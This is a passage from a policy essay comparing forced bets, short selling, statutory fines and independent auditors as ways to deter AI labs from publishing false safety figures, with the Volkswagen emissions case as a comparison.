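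Putting the bets on a registered exchange would solve some of these problems. The exchange would have to show that a contract was not easy to manipulate, which favours sealed tests over bets on thefts. In June 2026 the CFTC proposed a new way of reviewing contracts that involve certain activities, including anything unlawful. It would judge each contract individually instead of banning them all automatically, and could block one if dangers such as "perverse incentive effects" outweighed the information it produced (Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFTC Issues Prediction Market Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Public Interest Determinations* (2026)). A bet on stolen weights would qualify for review because its settlement depends on a crime. The CFTC approved a final rule on 4 December (Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026)).

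Under the June proposal, a review could take 90 days. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November, so the lab might replace a model before its review ended.

An exchange could list the contract but couldn't make a lab trade it. Congress would probably have to pass a law to require that. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft, has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection, so legislators seem more interested in outside checks than in betting. A state could try to require labs to trade, but the CFTC claims exclusive authority over swaps on registered exchanges. Large customers have more freedom. A government department could refuse to buy a model unless the lab accepted bets on its safety figures, though the public would still need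 a legal way to place them.

Free-speech law is another obstacle to making labs publish claims and pay when they are wrong. Gilbert's truth bounties avoid the problem because speakers volunteer. According to UVA Law, he had been looking for a way to police lies without violating the US Constitution. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social-media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. A measured failure rate is more like a nutrition label, which courts tend to allow. A compulsory estimate of the risk of catastrophe would look more like an opinion, and courts might strike it down.

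### Short selling as a substitute

Outsiders can already bet against several frontier labs without anyone's permission. Google and Meta have been public companies for years. SpaceX, which also develops AI models, listed its shares in June 2026, and Anthropic followed on 19 November.

Selling a lab's shares short is a much less precise bet than a wager on a failure rate. Suppose an investigator spends $50,000 to show that one of Anthropic's safety figures is false, and expects the news to lower the share price by 0.5%. She would have to short $10 million of shares to recover her costs, and an unrelated 2% rise in the price would lose her $200,000. If the lab claimed a failure rate of 1% and the true rate was 5%, staking $20,200 on each of two draws at the forced-bet odds used above would recover more than her $50,000 on average. Short selling suits someone who expects a scandal large enough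 to move the share price of a $1.5 trillion company, and few errors in a system card are that important.

A stock market listing gives a lab another reason to report accurately, because shareholders and the Securities and Exchange Commission can sue it over false statements that mattered to investors. Those could include statements in a system card. They would have to prove more than a bettor does, usually including that the lab knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

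### Fines and auditors

Legislators have so far preferred fines. The main laws on frontier AI already cover some false statements about safety.

| Law | What it can punish | Largest penalty | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless made reasonably and in good faith | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
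| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | False statements and missing safety reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State attorney general |
| EU AI Act, with fines for general-purpose models since August 2026 | Misleading information given to regulators, or failure to test for and reduce serious risks | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

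SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A false failure rate for everyday fraud requests would probably fall outside this definition. The law's fines are also small. If a lab has a 5% chance of getting caught, a $1 million fine deters only lies worth less than $50,000. The European penalty could reach $300 million for a lab with $10 billion in revenue, which would deter lies worth up to $15 million at the same 5% chance.

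A fine works only if somebody finds the false statement, and the White House has asked the labs to arrange the checking themselves. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The accord had no dates until December, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the companies only "aim" to have an independent board committee review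 compliance by the January date. For now, a company that missed a deadline would face embarrassment but no fine, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

An auditor whom the lab chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited polluted less. The accord could adopt all three changes without any wagers.

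A forced bet takes less money than audits and fines to deter the same lie when the claim is easy to test. Deterring the lab with $10 million a year to gain takes about $6.2 million in escrow if bettors know its true rate, but a $200 million fine if the chance of an audit is 5%. However, an honest lab has to tie up the escrow all year, while it pays no fine unless an auditor makes a mistake. The advantage disappears if bettors can't find out the true rate, because then nobody bets and the lab keeps its $10 million.

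Bets can also work faster than regulators. A bettor who knew that a figure was false could start winning money at the next weekly draw. Volkswagen sold its rigged diesels in the United States for about seven years before regulators made the deception public in September 2015.

Researchers at West Virginia University, working for a nonprofit, were the first to notice the problem with Volkswagen's cars. They measured emissions on the road and found far more pollution than the official tests had shown, but they couldn't show why. Volkswagen gave regulators misleading explanations for more than a year, and admitted to the software only after the regulators threatened not to approve its diesels for the following year. A forced bet could have paid the researchers for their measurements, but it couldn't have made Volkswagen explain its software.
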